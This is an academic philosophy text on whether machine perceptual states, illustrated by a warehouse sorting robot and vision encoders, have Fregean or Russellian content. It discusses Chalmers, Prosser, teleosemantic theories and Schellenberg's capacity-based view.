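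The robot is now in state S, and the parcel in front of it has P1. This is ordinary in warehouse A, and it could happen in warehouse B if someone had replaced the lamp above the belt with a white one. In the table, A and B are two centered worlds with the robot at the center, and the parcel has P1 in both.

| World considered as actual | Property that S attributes | Evaluated at A | Evaluated at B |
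|---|---|---|---|
| A | P1 | true | true |
| B | P2 | false | false |

The row fixes which property S attributes to the parcel, and the column fixes the world at which we check whether the parcel has it. If A is actual, S attributes P1. The parcel has P1 in A and would still have it in B, so both entries in that row are true. If B is actual, S attributes P2, which the parcel lacks in both worlds.

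The primary intension takes its values from the diagonal running from top left to bottom right, so it is true at A and false at B. If A is actual, the secondary intension takes its values from the top row, so it is true at both worlds. The example has the same structure as part of Chalmers's table of four worlds, with A corresponding to W1, B to W3, and S to the phenomenally red experience.

If the robot is in B, its state is inaccurate and it will put the parcel with the P2 parcels. The new condition therefore separates the robot's correct states from its errors, which the phenomenal condition could not do. If a second robot of the same build is in warehouse B while the first is in A, and both are in S, their states have the same Fregean content but different Russellian content, because one attributes P1 and the other P2.

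### Content that guides action

Chalmers's own work on belief supports the replacement. In *The Components of Content*, Chalmers (2002) divides the content of a thought into epistemic content and subjunctive content, which correspond to Fregean and Russellian content. Epistemic content depends only on the thinker's internal state, has its own truth conditions, and reflects the rational relations between thoughts. He models it with an epistemic intension, which is the same function as the primary intension unless some possibilities that reasoning cannot rule out correspond to no possible world.

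The definition of epistemic intension is a more exact version of the definition of a belief's primary intension. A scenario is a fully specific way the world might turn out to be, for all one could know by reasoning alone, and a centered world can usually represent it. Let D be a full description of a scenario that avoids words like "water", whose extension depends on the speaker's surroundings. The epistemic intension of a thought T is true at that scenario if and only if ideal reasoning without further observation could establish "if D, then T". Chalmers's thought "I am a philosopher" is true at a scenario centered on Immanuel Kant, since anyone who accepted "I am Kant" should conclude "I am a philosopher".

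The definition requires a connection between accepting one thing and accepting another, which looks like a matter of functional role. It does not require the thinker to have experiences of any particular kind. Chalmers's work on perception suggests a similar view, since he describes differences in mode of presentation as mirroring differences in cognitive role.

Chalmers also argues that epistemic content guides action. In an example from David Kaplan, a man's trousers catch fire while someone else watches. Both believe that this man's trousers are on fire, and their beliefs have the same subjunctive content, but the man may jump into a river while the onlooker just sits there. The epistemic contents of their beliefs differ because only the man thinks of the person in danger as himself. By contrast, two people who each think "I am hungry" tend to act alike, although their thoughts are about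 different people. Chalmers concludes from such cases that changing only the subjunctive content of a thought would not change the thinker's movements, whereas changing its epistemic content could.

The two robots fit this pattern. Each reaches for the left-hand bin when it is in S, although one attributes P1 and the other P2, and they share the condition. But this is weak evidence that they have epistemic content, because the two networks also perform the same computation, which could explain the matching movements. Chalmers assumes that the man and the onlooker have beliefs, and asks which part of the content of those beliefs explains what they do, but it is still an open question whether the robots have any such content.

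A functionalist can hold that the functional role of S determines which condition S has, without being that condition. This helps answer the objection that, because a functional role is a feature of the representing state, the functionalist has confused a mode of presentation with a manner of representation. The reply relies on a distinction of Stalnaker's that Stanley uses in *Constructing Meanings*. A descriptive theory assigns meanings to expressions, while a foundational theory identifies the facts that give the expressions those meanings. As Stanley reads Chalmers, a thinker's dispositions belong only to the foundational theory, and the functionalist can treat the role of S the same way.

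The proposal needs some kind of narrow content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002) describes it as controversial whether there is any narrow content and, if there is, how a thinker's internal properties determine it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, the more popular position is externalism, the view that contents depend on things outside the thinker. An externalist who rejects narrow content altogether would say that the robots share a type of state but no content.

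### Prosser's diagonal theory

Prosser (2007), in *The Two-Dimensional Content of Consciousness*, offers a theory of experience with a more explicit link to functional role. The theory uses Stalnaker's diagonal proposition, which is true at a world if what the state or utterance would represent in that world is true there. Prosser's example is the sentence "Le Corbusier was an architect". In a world where "Le Corbusier" names the comedian Stan Laurel and "architect" means comedian, the sentence would be true, so the diagonal proposition is true at that world. Le Corbusier's real name was Charles-Edouard Jeanneret, so in the actual world "Charles-Edouard Jeanneret was an architect" attributes the same profession to the same man. But the two names refer to different people in some worlds, so the two sentences have different diagonal propositions. Prosser takes this to explain why someone could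 learn something from one sentence that she had not learned from the other.

He then divides the functional role of a perceptual state into three parts. The "in" part is the sensory inputs that typically cause the state, the "out" part is the behaviour it typically causes, and the "sideways" part is its interactions with other internal states. Prosser assumes, roughly, that a state represents whatever it covaries with, so the "in" part fixes what the state represents in the outside world, which is its Russellian content. But two subjects could have states with the same typical causes and different sideways roles. Prosser thinks that phenomenal character depends mainly on the sideways role, so he concludes that phenomenal character can vary while Russellian content stays the same.

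In the opposite case, which is like that of Jack and Jill, the character stays the same while Russellian content varies. Prosser takes his example from Ned Block's Inverted Earth, a planet where everything has the complementary colour to its counterpart on Earth and the inhabitants have inverted visual systems. Prosser argues that ripe tomatoes cause experiences with the same diagonal content on both planets, if we use centered worlds to allow for the difference in subject and place. The two robots in state S are a mechanical version of this case.

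On Prosser's theory, the diagonal content of an experience is that the experience is veridical (accurate). The sideways role determines this content, and no belief about the experience is necessary. For example, a sudden pain in the ear regularly has certain effects on the rest of the brain, such as a readiness to wince. Because these effects covary with the pain, Prosser says that together they represent its occurrence. The effects of a perceptual state also represent the state as veridical, because they normally lead to actions that would serve the organism if things were as the state represents them.

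A robot could have states with this structure. S might regularly change certain later activations, and these would move the arm in a way that suits the robot's task if the parcel has the property that S attributes. Prosser writes about evolved organisms, whose perceptual systems have the function of representing their surroundings correctly. To extend his account to a robot, a functionalist would have to say that training can give a network such a function. Prosser's theory would not imply that the robot is conscious, because he claims only that this sort of higher-order representation is necessary for consciousness and takes no position on what would be sufficient.

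Prosser shows how something internal to a system could fix a content that its typical causes leave open. But he offers the theory as an account of conscious experience and does not work out how diagonal content relates to Chalmers's Fregean content. The assumption about covariance is also very permissive, as Prosser acknowledges when he calls it crude, since it implies that a smoke alarm represents smoke.

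### The triviality objection

One can work out a diagonal proposition for anything that has a meaning. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms, and a certain bend means that the room is at 60 degrees. If the factory had used a different alloy, the same bend would have meant 50 degrees. The diagonal proposition of the bend is true at a world if the room there is at whatever temperature the bend means there. One can do the same for a smoke alarm or a word on a road sign. If this is all Fregean content is, a vision network has it only in the sense that a road sign does.

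The objection also applies to the functionalist's condition. Some temperature normally causes that bend in that thermostat, so "the property that normally causes this bend in this system" picks out a property just as the condition for S does. Anyone can write a description of this form for any state with a normal cause, but its being true does not show that the state represents anything under that description.

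The functionalist's best reply is to require more of Fregean content than a diagonal proposition. Chalmers distinguishes epistemic intensions from contextual intensions, which one finds by asking whether a thought would be true as it occurs in a given scenario. Prosser's diagonals are contextual intensions. The thought "someone is thinking" shows the difference. Its epistemic intension is false at a scenario without thinkers, because accepting that such a scenario is actual would commit one to denying the thought. Its contextual intension has no value there, because the thought does not occur. The sentence "2 + 2 = 4" also shows the difference. In a world where people use the numeral "4" for the number five, the sentence is false as uttered, so its diagonal proposition is false at that world. Yet reasoning alone establishes that 2 + 2 = 4, so its epistemic intension is true in every scenario.

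For the robot, the diagonal proposition and the functionalist's condition agree at A and B because the robot is in S in both. They differ elsewhere. If the robot is switched off with a P1 parcel in front of it in warehouse A, the functionalist's condition holds because the parcel has the property that normally causes S in this system, but the diagonal proposition has no value because there is no state to evaluate. Technicians might also rebuild the robot so that the activation pattern that used to realize S now serves as a low-battery warning. In that case, the diagonal proposition of that pattern is true if the battery is low, whatever is on the belt.

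An epistemic intension adds rational connections between the state and hypotheses about the world. A thermostat has no such connections. An engineer who learns about the alloy can work out that the bend means 50 degrees, but the thermostat cannot take in this information and will switch the heating on at the same bend as before. A functionalist who wants to avoid triviality can therefore say that S has Fregean content only if the system itself has such connections.

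### Testing a network for rational connections

The simplest version of the sorting robot fails this requirement. Its policy turns camera frames into arm movements, and whenever it is in S it reaches for the left-hand bin. It has no input through which it could learn about the lamps, and no state that represents the kind of lighting. Only the people who built it can say that S would indicate P2 in warehouse B.

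An experimenter could give the robot a vision-language model that can read messages from the staff, then show it the same camera frame several times with a different message each time. One message says that the lamps are white, another that they have the tint of warehouse B, and a third that someone has repainted the floor. After each message, the experimenter asks which reflectance the parcel has. If the system has the right connections, it should answer P1 after the first message and P2 after the second, and the third should not affect its answer. It should also be able to reason from reflectance to lighting. If a parcel has put it in S and it learns from a label that the parcel has P2, it should become more confident that the lamps are tinted.

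A good test would need to rule out some less interesting explanations. The message might change the visual state itself, in which case the system would be in a different state, not drawing a different conclusion from S. The experimenter can guard against this by recording S in the vision encoder before the text has any influence. She can also copy the activations for S into a run with a different picture to check that the answer depends on S. A system that had seen every lamp during training might have memorised the answers, so some of the lamps should be new to it.

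If the robot passed, its responses would trace part of a function from scenarios to properties, with value P1 at A and P2 at B. This is much more than we get from the thermostat, whose diagonal we have to calculate ourselves. However, the reasoning would happen in the language model, after the encoder had produced S. Chalmers faces the same gap in humans, and bridges it with beliefs that take an experience at face value. The functionalist needs a similar link between S and the later states. Without one, the test will show only that the language model has Fregean content and takes S as an input.

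A failure would be harder to interpret. Chalmers defines epistemic intensions by ideal reasoning, so a person's mistake about a scenario does not change the content of her thought. A network that fails might likewise have the relevant connections but be unable to follow them very far, or it might lack those connections. Telling these cases apart requires a standard for what the network ought to conclude, and its actual outputs do not supply one. The functionalist could test whether the network's answers improve when it has more time to reason or gets the information in smaller steps, since a limit on capacity should then matter less.

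Stanley argues that the idealisation causes trouble even for human thought. Two simple terms get the same epistemic intension if ideal reasoning alone can establish that they have the same extension, even though learning this may take a real discovery. He cites Erwin Schrödinger's proof that the matrix and wave formulations of quantum mechanics are mathematically equivalent, and suggests that similar equivalences could hold between simple terms of two theories. Chalmers can distinguish complex expressions such as "77 × 33" and "2541" by giving them structured contents with different parts, but simple terms have no such parts. Stanley concludes that a theory of this kind is not properly Fregean, since for Frege a mathematical discovery is as much a discovery as an empirical one.

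The problem could arise for a robot too. Imagine that one simple state responds to triangles with three equal sides and another to triangles with three equal angles. By a theorem of Euclidean geometry these are the same triangles, so ideal reasoning would give the two states the same intension. Yet the robot might sort triangles into different bins depending on which state it was in, so the states would differ in functional role despite sharing an intension. A functionalist could treat this difference in role as a difference in content, but would then have to explain what distinguishes the two conditions if no scenario does. Without such an explanation, the difference is in the manner of representation rather than in the content.

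### Thermostats, maps and generalized attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) considers how to describe what AI systems represent without first deciding whether they have minds. He focuses on propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. He argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough. The sorting robot's concepts of a P1 parcel and the left-hand bin might both be active because it represents that such a parcel is in the bin, or because it has the goal of putting one there.

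People usually understand beliefs and desires as mental states, so Chalmers introduces generalized propositional attitudes, which include models, goals and probabilities in systems that may not have minds. They also include representations that are not structured like sentences, such as a mouse's map-like representation of places or the states of a bee sensing its surroundings. These can still represent the world accurately or inaccurately, and one can specify their contents as sets of possible worlds or as spatial structures. Chalmers finds it plausible that a thermostat represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70.

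This gives the functionalist a category for S that does not presuppose a mind. But the category includes thermostats, so belonging to it is not evidence of Fregean structure. The thermostat's state may just attribute a temperature to the room, which is a Russellian content. Chalmers himself says that it will take work to define the conditions for having such attitudes and their role in explaining action. A mouse is harder to classify. If it finds a passage blocked and changes its expectations about what lies beyond, one of its states affects another in a way that resembles inference, even though neither state is like a sentence.

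Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given time, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from standing ones, which it would encode in its weights. S is a momentary pattern of activations, whereas the lamp test measures the disposition to conclude P1 under white lamps and P2 under tinted ones, which is encoded in the weights. Two networks could therefore have the same pattern of activations when they see a parcel but differ in Fregean content, because only one would treat the pattern differently on learning about the lamps.

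### Whether anything is presented to anyone

Someone who thinks consciousness is necessary can grant that the robot passes the test and still object that nothing is presented to anyone. When Ann looks at her apple, a colour appears to her, and the mode of presentation is the way it appears. The robot has a state with a normal cause and some useful effects, but the parcel does not look any way to anyone. The objector might conclude that S comes with a condition, but that this condition is not a mode of presentation.

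The functionalist can answer that Chalmers's definition of a mode of presentation does not require the condition to appear to anyone. Beliefs support this answer, since Chalmers notes that he believes Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. His belief still picks out the city in some way, although no way of picking it out is present to his mind. If the purpose of Fregean content is to explain how a system reasons and acts, a state can serve it without anything appearing to anyone.

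The defender can reply that a sleeping person could wake up and think about Paris, whereas the robot could never become aware of anything. Searle requires this possibility of awareness. The functionalist will ask what it adds, given that the sleeper's belief already has truth conditions and a place in her reasoning.

A more modest defence of the importance of consciousness draws on Chalmers's argument that one could in principle work out all truths about the world from its physical truths, its phenomenal truths, the facts about one's own position in it, and a statement that there is nothing else. How things look may thus be part of the information people use to judge what "red" picks out. If so, human colour concepts are sensitive to phenomenal facts in a way that a robot's states need not be, and the two would differ in Fregean content even where both picked out P1. Functionalists can accept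 this, since they claim only that machines can have some modes of presentation, not that machines share ours.

A follower of Searle would go further and say that S has no accuracy condition of its own, only one that the engineers read into it. The lamp test would not change this person's mind. But if the robot gave the right answers for lamps that were not in its training and that its engineers had never considered, it would be harder to maintain that S was connected to the properties of parcels only in the engineers' interpretation.

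## The view that tracking the world gives Russellian content and nothing more is needed

The functionalist gives the sorting robot's state S two contents, the property P1 and a condition that picks out P1. A Russellian can accept the first but question whether the second is needed. If S attributes P1 to the parcel, S already has an accuracy condition, and S together with its effects on the arm explains what the robot does. On this view, a state gets its content by tracking features of the world in the right way, and neither consciousness nor a mode of presentation is required. It is hard to define tracking in a way that still allows a state to be mistaken.

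### Information and function

Smoke carries information about fire because there is rarely smoke without fire. On a strict definition, a state carries the information that there is a red book ahead if the probability of a red book, given the state, is 1. A looser definition requires only that a red book is more likely given the state than without it. Information in this sense exists wherever there are reliable connections, so tree rings carry information about a tree's age even if nobody counts them.

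Information alone does not allow for error. Suppose a network has entered state R a hundred times, ninety-five times in front of a red book and five times in front of a red box in poor light. We would like to say that R represents a red book and that the network was wrong five times. But on the strict definition, R does not carry the information that there is a red book, because the probability of a red book given R is only 0.95. It carries the information that there is either a red book or a red box in poor light, one of which was there every time. If R's content is whatever it carries information about, R has never been wrong. The looser definition does not mark the five cases as mistakes either, because R also raises the probability of a red box in poor light.

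Teleological theories add the notion of a function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce. A diseased heart still has this function, so we can say it is failing. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, explain that teleological theories treat representations like any other biological trait, such as a cat's whiskers. Cats that could represent birds ate better and left more descendants. If a state of the cat has the function of carrying information about birds, it represents a bird even when a blowing leaf triggers it, and is then inaccurate. The same goes for R if something in the network's past favoured R because of the ninety-five books.

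This makes content depend on history. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person that comes into existence by chance. Swampman has no ancestors, so none of his traits were selected for anything, and a theory that bases content on evolution implies that his states have no content. On the same reasoning, a network whose weights came together by chance would represent nothing, though it might sort pictures as well as a trained one. Anyone who thinks that content depends on what a system can do now will count this against the theory.

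Ordinary copying is less of a problem. Cappelen and Dever ask what happens if a network learns from photographs of ducks in Oslo and someone then emails a copy to a computer in Austin. A teleologist can answer that the copy has its weights because of what those weights did in the original, much as a kitten's heart gets its function from the hearts of earlier cats.

### Two conditions for reference in a network

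Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply these ideas to neural networks in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They start from Stevan Harnad's puzzle about someone who tries to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. She can keep looking up symbols forever without finding out what any of them stands for. A language model, which turns words into vectors (lists of numbers) and computes with those, seems to be in the same position.

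Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five proposed ways to "ground" a system's symbols. They argue that only referential grounding solves the puzzle, because only it connects a representation to the thing it represents. Harnad's own solution was to connect symbols to sensory representations. But linking the word "football" to stored images of kicking only links one representation to another, and doesn't explain how the images connect to footballs. So a network's visual states need an account of their content as much as its words do. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

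In a 2026 blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière state two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect causal chain. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system to persist or reproduce.

They argue that even models trained only on text can meet both conditions. People write text in response to the world, so text carries information about the world. Developers then train chatbots to give accurate answers, and accuracy depends on how the world is. States that help the model answer correctly survive this training because of the information they carry. More tentatively, they suggest that training to predict text may sometimes be enough. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that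 track the positions of the pieces, because these states help it predict the next move.

Reference therefore requires neither a camera nor a body, and neither is enough for it. A network that receives pixels may have learned only about patterns in pixels, and a language model that issues commands to a robot does not gain new abilities to refer just because the robot moves. However, these claims are about reference in general, and a model without sensors could refer to red books without being able to perceive them.

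The 2026 post also discusses vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which turn images and instructions into movements. Developers train these models jointly on images, language, and records of the robot's posture and movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training preserves at least some of the resulting states because they help the system choose actions that produce a certain result in the world. These models are a better case for perceptual content than a language model with a camera added afterwards, because training selects their states based on both what the system senses and what it achieves.

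### Applying the conditions to an encoder and a robot

Suppose engineers have trained a vision encoder to name what is in a photograph, and R is the activation pattern that leads it to answer "red book". R meets the first condition if red books reliably cause it. Light from a book reaches a camera, the camera stores pixel values, and the encoder computes R from them.

The second condition depends on the training. For each photograph, an algorithm compared the network's answer with a person's label and adjusted the weights to bring the answer closer to the label. The person had written "red book" because she saw a red book in the photograph. So weights that produced R for such photographs survived because R carried information about red books. This gives R the function of carrying that information, and R is inaccurate when a red box in poor light triggers it.

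Training an encoder to fill in missing parts of pictures gives a less clear result. The algorithm compares the network's guesses with the missing pixel values, so success depends directly only on pixels. Training might preserve a state because it carries information about which pixels tend to go together, and then its content would concern the image. But the board-game argument suggests how the content could still concern objects such as books, since tracking them may be the best way to guess the missing pixels. Whether networks do track such distal features is an empirical question.

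The task also affects whether the content has Russellian structure. If the network only had to list the colours and objects in each photograph, it could do so without distinguishing a red book beside a blue cup from a blue book beside a red cup. Training would then give no state the function of carrying information about which thing was red. Training would give some state that function if the network had to report the colour of the book.

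The sorting robot can meet the conditions without anyone labelling pictures. Suppose it learned in warehouse A, where it was rewarded whenever a parcel with P1 ended up in the left-hand bin. P1 caused S through the camera, and training preserved S because it sent the arm left when a parcel with P1 was on the belt. S therefore has the function of carrying the information that the thing on the belt has P1. This is an existential Russellian content, since it attributes a property to something at a place. If the robot had learned from demonstrations, it would have succeeded by matching a person's movements, and its link to the parcels would have depended on that person seeing them.

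Suppose the engineers stop training the robot and move it to warehouse B, where the tinted lamps make P2 cause S. The functionalist had to say which surroundings count as normal. The teleologist can answer that they are the surroundings in which S was useful during training. The robot is therefore wrong each time a parcel with P2 puts it in S, even after a month in B. A second robot with an identical network is correct in the same situation if it learned in B. The robots' states differ in Russellian content, and no one could discover this by inspecting their networks alone.

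### What a stop sign detector detects

Cappelen and Dever also look for content outside the machine, but they start from theories of language. They compare content to the value of a banknote, which depends on how people use it. Nobody could discover why a banknote is valuable by examining its molecules. Similarly, they argue, we should not expect to find out what a network's output means by following its calculations.

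One of their examples is StopSignDetector, a network that processes images from a car's camera and makes a red light blink. The programmer's intention does not seem to determine what the blink means. Suppose she decides that it will signal giraffes from now on, but leaves the code alone. If her intention determined its meaning, the network would now be a giraffe detector that works very badly. It is much more natural to say that it is still a stop sign detector and that she has misdescribed it.

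Another suggestion is that the blink means whatever property of photographs actually triggers it. That property is probably too complicated for anyone to grasp, and it need not coincide with the presence of a stop sign. A few pieces of coloured tape may be enough to make such a network miss a stop sign. We call this a misclassification, but if the blink were only about the complicated property, the network would have made no mistake, because the altered image lacks it.

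Cappelen and Dever's own proposal adapts Saul Kripke's account of names. For Kripke, a name refers to whatever people originally attached it to, and later speakers inherit the reference even if they know little about the thing. They suggest that training can play the part of the original attachment. Their example is an imaginary program that assesses credit risk, but the proposal also applies to stop signs. The network's output is attached to stop signs because people labeled each training photograph as showing a stop sign or not, and a scoring function gave the network better scores for agreeing with them.

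The view leaves open what determines an output's meaning. Suppose the coders mislabelled three billboards as stop signs. If the output means the property the coders intended to mark, it still means "stop sign". If it means whatever all the photographs with that label have in common, it means something like "stop sign or one of these three billboards".

Two networks trained on the same photographs but with different scoring functions might also end up attached to different properties. Suppose a photograph shows a stop sign but the network gives this a probability of only 0.01. The Brier score adds the squared errors for the two categories, so the penalty is 2 × 0.99², or about 1.96. If the probability falls to 0.001, the penalty rises by less than 2 per cent, to about 2.00. Log-loss, which is the negative logarithm (here to base 10) of the probability given to the right answer, rises from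 2 to 3, or by 50 per cent. Training with log-loss therefore discourages extreme mistakes more strongly.

Cappelen and Dever propose choosing whichever of these versions of the theory gives human interpreters the most knowledge. This is sensible if the aim is to learn from a machine's outputs, but it makes content depend partly on what people want to know. Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions do not mention interpreters, so they are a better basis for the claim that tracking is enough.

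Cappelen and Dever use a teleological theory to explain how a system attributes a property to an object. On this theory, an inner act attributes a property if its function is to produce judgements that guide action. They mention wasps that trainers taught to find the explosive TNT by lacing it with sugar. A wasp's inner act counts as an attribution partly because it makes the wasp fly to something that smells of TNT and try to extract sugar from it. The same could be true of a state of StopSignDetector that makes a self-driving car stop at a sign.

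### One content, two vehicles

If tracking supplies all the content there is, the Russellian still has to explain how an astronomer can accept that Hesperus is bright but doubt that Phosphorus is. The Russellian's answer is that she has two vehicles with the same content and has not connected them. Similarly, someone might list one person twice in her address book, under a maiden name and a married name, and send that person two invitations.

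A robot could be in a similar position if one of its cameras shows the spine of book B and another shows the cover. Each image produces a pattern of activations that attributes redness to B. If the policy has no step that merges the two patterns, the robot may plan to fetch two books. An engineer can explain the plan by pointing out the missing step, without mentioning modes of presentation.

Russellians can also appeal to manners of representation, and Chalmers himself does this in one case. Someone looks at two red points of light against a black background and shifts her attention from one to the other. Her experience changes, but it does not obviously represent anything different. Chalmers considers whether the light she attends to might look more salient. If no such difference in content can be found, he would say that she represents the same things in a different manner, because she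 attends to a different light. A Russellian can ask why the same answer would not work for other supposed differences in mode of presentation.

Sometimes a Russellian can explain a difference in experience by adding a further represented property. In Christopher Peacocke's example, a perceiver sees two trees as equally tall, though the nearer one takes up more of her visual field. Tye replies that her experience also represents how far away the trees are, or the visual angles they take up. A similar reply is available for the red book that lies half in shadow. The perceiver sees one colour and two levels of light, and all of these can be constituents of a Russellian content.

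A Fregean can reply that a vehicle, such as a pattern of activations, has no accuracy conditions and so is not itself true or false. When the astronomer learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus, the Russellian content of her discovery is trivial and rules out nothing. Her two vehicles explain why she was surprised, but not what she was wrong about. Likewise, the robot's two states are both accurate, because B is red, yet the robot is making a mistake.

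The Russellian can locate the mistake in another state, which falsely represents that there are two books. The astronomer may also have falsely believed that different bodies shine in the evening and the morning. But the Fregean will ask why it was reasonable for her to form that belief if all she had to go on were two states that attribute brightness to Venus. Explaining this requires mentioning conditions such as being visible in the evening. The two sides still disagree about whether these conditions belong to the content of the original states or to further beliefs.

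The Russellian has the stronger argument about a simple robot. The robot's policy has two patterns but no step that connects them, and nothing in it represents how either pattern picks out its object. A system that passed the lamp test would be a harder case. The Russellian can say that the lamps help determine which property S attributes without being part of the content of S. But if the system draws a different conclusion from S when the lamps are different, the connection between S and the lamps is part of its reasoning, and it is harder to defend an account that leaves this connection out of the system's content altogether.

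### Would such a machine also have experiences?

Tye and Dretske are reductive representationalists. They hold that tracking provides content, and also that the phenomenal character of seeing red is identical to representing physical redness in a certain way. If the encoder's state R represents that something is red, then on their theories there is a further question of whether the encoder experiences red.

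Content alone would not give an artificial system a conscious experience, since people also represent things unconsciously. In blindsight, for instance, people with damage to the visual cortex can respond to things they say they cannot see. According to Chalmers, Tye therefore adds that the state must be poised to play a certain role in controlling speech and action. Dretske is less explicit, but in some places he requires the state to play an appropriate role in forming beliefs.

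An encoder on its own controls neither speech nor action. The sorting robot's state S controls an arm, but the robot cannot speak, so Tye's condition would have to specify whether action alone is enough. A vision-language-action model comes closer to meeting the condition if the same visual states guide its movements and its answers to questions. Whether a machine meets Dretske's condition depends on whether any of its later states are beliefs. If a machine met every condition, these theories would imply that it was conscious. Anyone sure that it was not would have to reject the theories or add another condition.

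Chalmers thinks this part of their theories has little support. The arguments for representationalism suggest that phenomenal character goes together with representing something in a phenomenal manner, but they do not show that this manner is just a functional role. Tye defends his condition mostly by noting that it gives the right result about blindsight. A Russellian about machines can therefore accept the account of content and leave open whether those machines are conscious.

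The teleological theory also conflicts with Chalmers's view about duplicates. His principle of organizational invariance implies that a silicon duplicate of Ann that came together by accident would have experiences like hers. But its states would have no history of selection. If content requires such a history, and experience is a kind of representation, the duplicate would have neither content nor experience, at least until it had learned something.

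### The objection that the content is borrowed

Some critics think that any content in a machine's states comes from people. In a comment on the 2026 post, Wolfgang Stegemann says that meaning enters the system through the people who write the training texts, set the targets and interpret the outputs. He says that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causes make no difference in principle. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, compares the system to a PID controller, a standard feedback device that can hold an oven at a set temperature. He points out that engineers also tune the controller so that its internal states guide successful behaviour. In both cases, people judge what counts as success.

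*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a version of this idea on which a system can have content derived from its designers' intentions. A thermostat has no intentions, but its display can state a truth about the temperature because its designers made it to do so. ChatGPT's sentences likewise have truth values because of what its designers intended, so an exact duplicate that arose by accident would not state any truths.

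The thermometer comparison leaves out the second of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, which requires selection as well as correlation. They also do not claim that a system with content understands anything. Designers' intentions are a poor explanation of what a network's inner states represent, because engineers usually do not plan those states or know what they do. The sorting robot's engineers chose a reward but did not choose S, which training preserved because it helped to put parcels in the right bins. If they had mistakenly believed that S responded to parcel size, this belief would not have made S represent size, any more than the programmer's announcement turned a stop sign detector into a giraffe detector.

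Kryszak's remaining point is that people set the standard of success. But trainers also decided that the wasps should look for TNT, and it would be strange to conclude that a wasp's states are about TNT only because the trainers interpret them that way. A function can be real even if people brought it about for their own purposes. The PID controller is a harder case, since its settings also survived because of what they did. A teleologist can allow it some very simple content. Alternatively, they can require that the system learned the state itself, but then they would have to explain why learning matters more than tuning by hand.

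The critic can also point out that the wasp gets the sugar, whereas a robot gains nothing by putting a parcel in the right bin. Cappelen and Dever leave open whether the relevant purpose is the designers', the system's own survival, or that of people and machine together. Coelho Mollo and Millière require a state to have helped the system persist or reproduce, which for a network can only mean that its states last through training or that people copy it. If content requires a system to which success matters, as it does to a hungry wasp, the sorting robot has no content of its own, however well it tracks reflectance.

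## The view that perception consists in capacities to single out objects and properties

Teleological theories make a robot's perceptual content depend on what its training selected, and perhaps on whether success matters to the robot. Susanna Schellenberg and Tyler Burge start instead with what a perceiver can do. For Schellenberg, to perceive is to use capacities to tell things apart and single them out, and these capacities explain what modes of presentation are. For Burge, perception begins when a system can separate a feature of the world from the changing stimulus at its sensors. Unlike Chalmers, neither puts experiences into the content of colour perception, and neither thinks that a reliable link to the world is enough for content. Relationalists disagree with both because they deny that perception has accuracy conditions.

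### Two deer and one kind of experience

On Monday someone on a train sees a deer. On Tuesday she sees a different deer, but everything looks exactly the same. In *Fregean Particularism*, Schellenberg (2019) uses this case to set two tasks for a theory of perception. The theory should explain how the two experiences can have the same phenomenal character, which a hallucination might also share. It should also explain how the particular deer makes a difference to the perceptual state itself, not only to its cause.

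An existential content leaves out the individual animal, and a content with the animal as a constituent is unavailable in hallucination. Some Russellians therefore give hallucinations a content with a gap where the object should be. Schellenberg objects that such a content has too little structure. If someone hallucinates a green dragon playing a red piano, the content has two gaps, distinguished only by the properties attached to them. The Russellian must also allow that people can be aware of properties that nothing has, such as an impossibly saturated red.

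Her own proposal begins with perceptual capacities. Discriminating a thing means registering some difference between it and its surroundings, and singling it out means selecting it. A person who sees a red apple among leaves may discriminate its red from their green, or its round outline from their oval ones. Singling out matters because someone may tell red from blue whether they see something red or something blue, but they single out an instance of red in the first case and an instance of blue in the second.

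Let C be a capacity to single out cups and W a capacity to single out instances of white. C(c1) is the mode of presentation that results when C singles out cup c1, and W(w1) is the one that results when W singles out w1, that cup's instance of white. Cup c2 is exactly similar to c1 but has its own instance of white, w2. Cup c3 is grey. The table gives the token content of four experiences with the same phenomenal character.

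| Case | Token content |
|---|---|
| Someone sees the white cup c1 | ⟨C(c1), W(w1)⟩ |
| She sees the white cup c2 | ⟨C(c2), W(w2)⟩ |
| She sees the grey cup c3, which looks white | ⟨C(c3), W(__)⟩ |
| She hallucinates a white cup | ⟨C(__), W(__)⟩ |

All four experiences have the same content type, ⟨C[ ], W[ ]⟩, because she uses the same capacities each time. This shared type explains why the experiences are alike. Their token contents differ because they also depend on what, if anything, the capacities single out. In the illusion she singles out a cup but no instance of white, and in the hallucination she singles out neither. The gaps are inside the modes of presentation, so two hallucinated objects can still have different modes.

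Schellenberg holds that a content with gaps can be inaccurate, though one might object that it makes no definite claim and so cannot be. She compares it to saying that Pegasus lives in her apartment. Since the name refers to nothing, the statement is not an accurate claim about who lives there, and she counts this failure as a kind of inaccuracy. By the same reasoning, someone who hallucinates a red book exactly where one happens to be lying has an inaccurate experience, because she has not singled out that book.

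Chalmers explains the two deer with two contents, a Fregean condition that both experiences share and a Russellian content that may differ. Schellenberg thinks one content is enough. On her view, the content type is only a schema, so the token content alone determines when an experience is accurate. She also doubts that a condition any suitable animal could meet explains how the perceiver is connected to this particular deer. Chalmers can reply that the condition "the object causing this experience" picks out a particular deer once we fix the perceiver and the time. They disagree about whether meeting a condition is the same as being the object the perceiver singles out. Schellenberg thinks it is not, so a mode of presentation in her sense is more than a condition on extension, and the object itself helps determine which mode it is.

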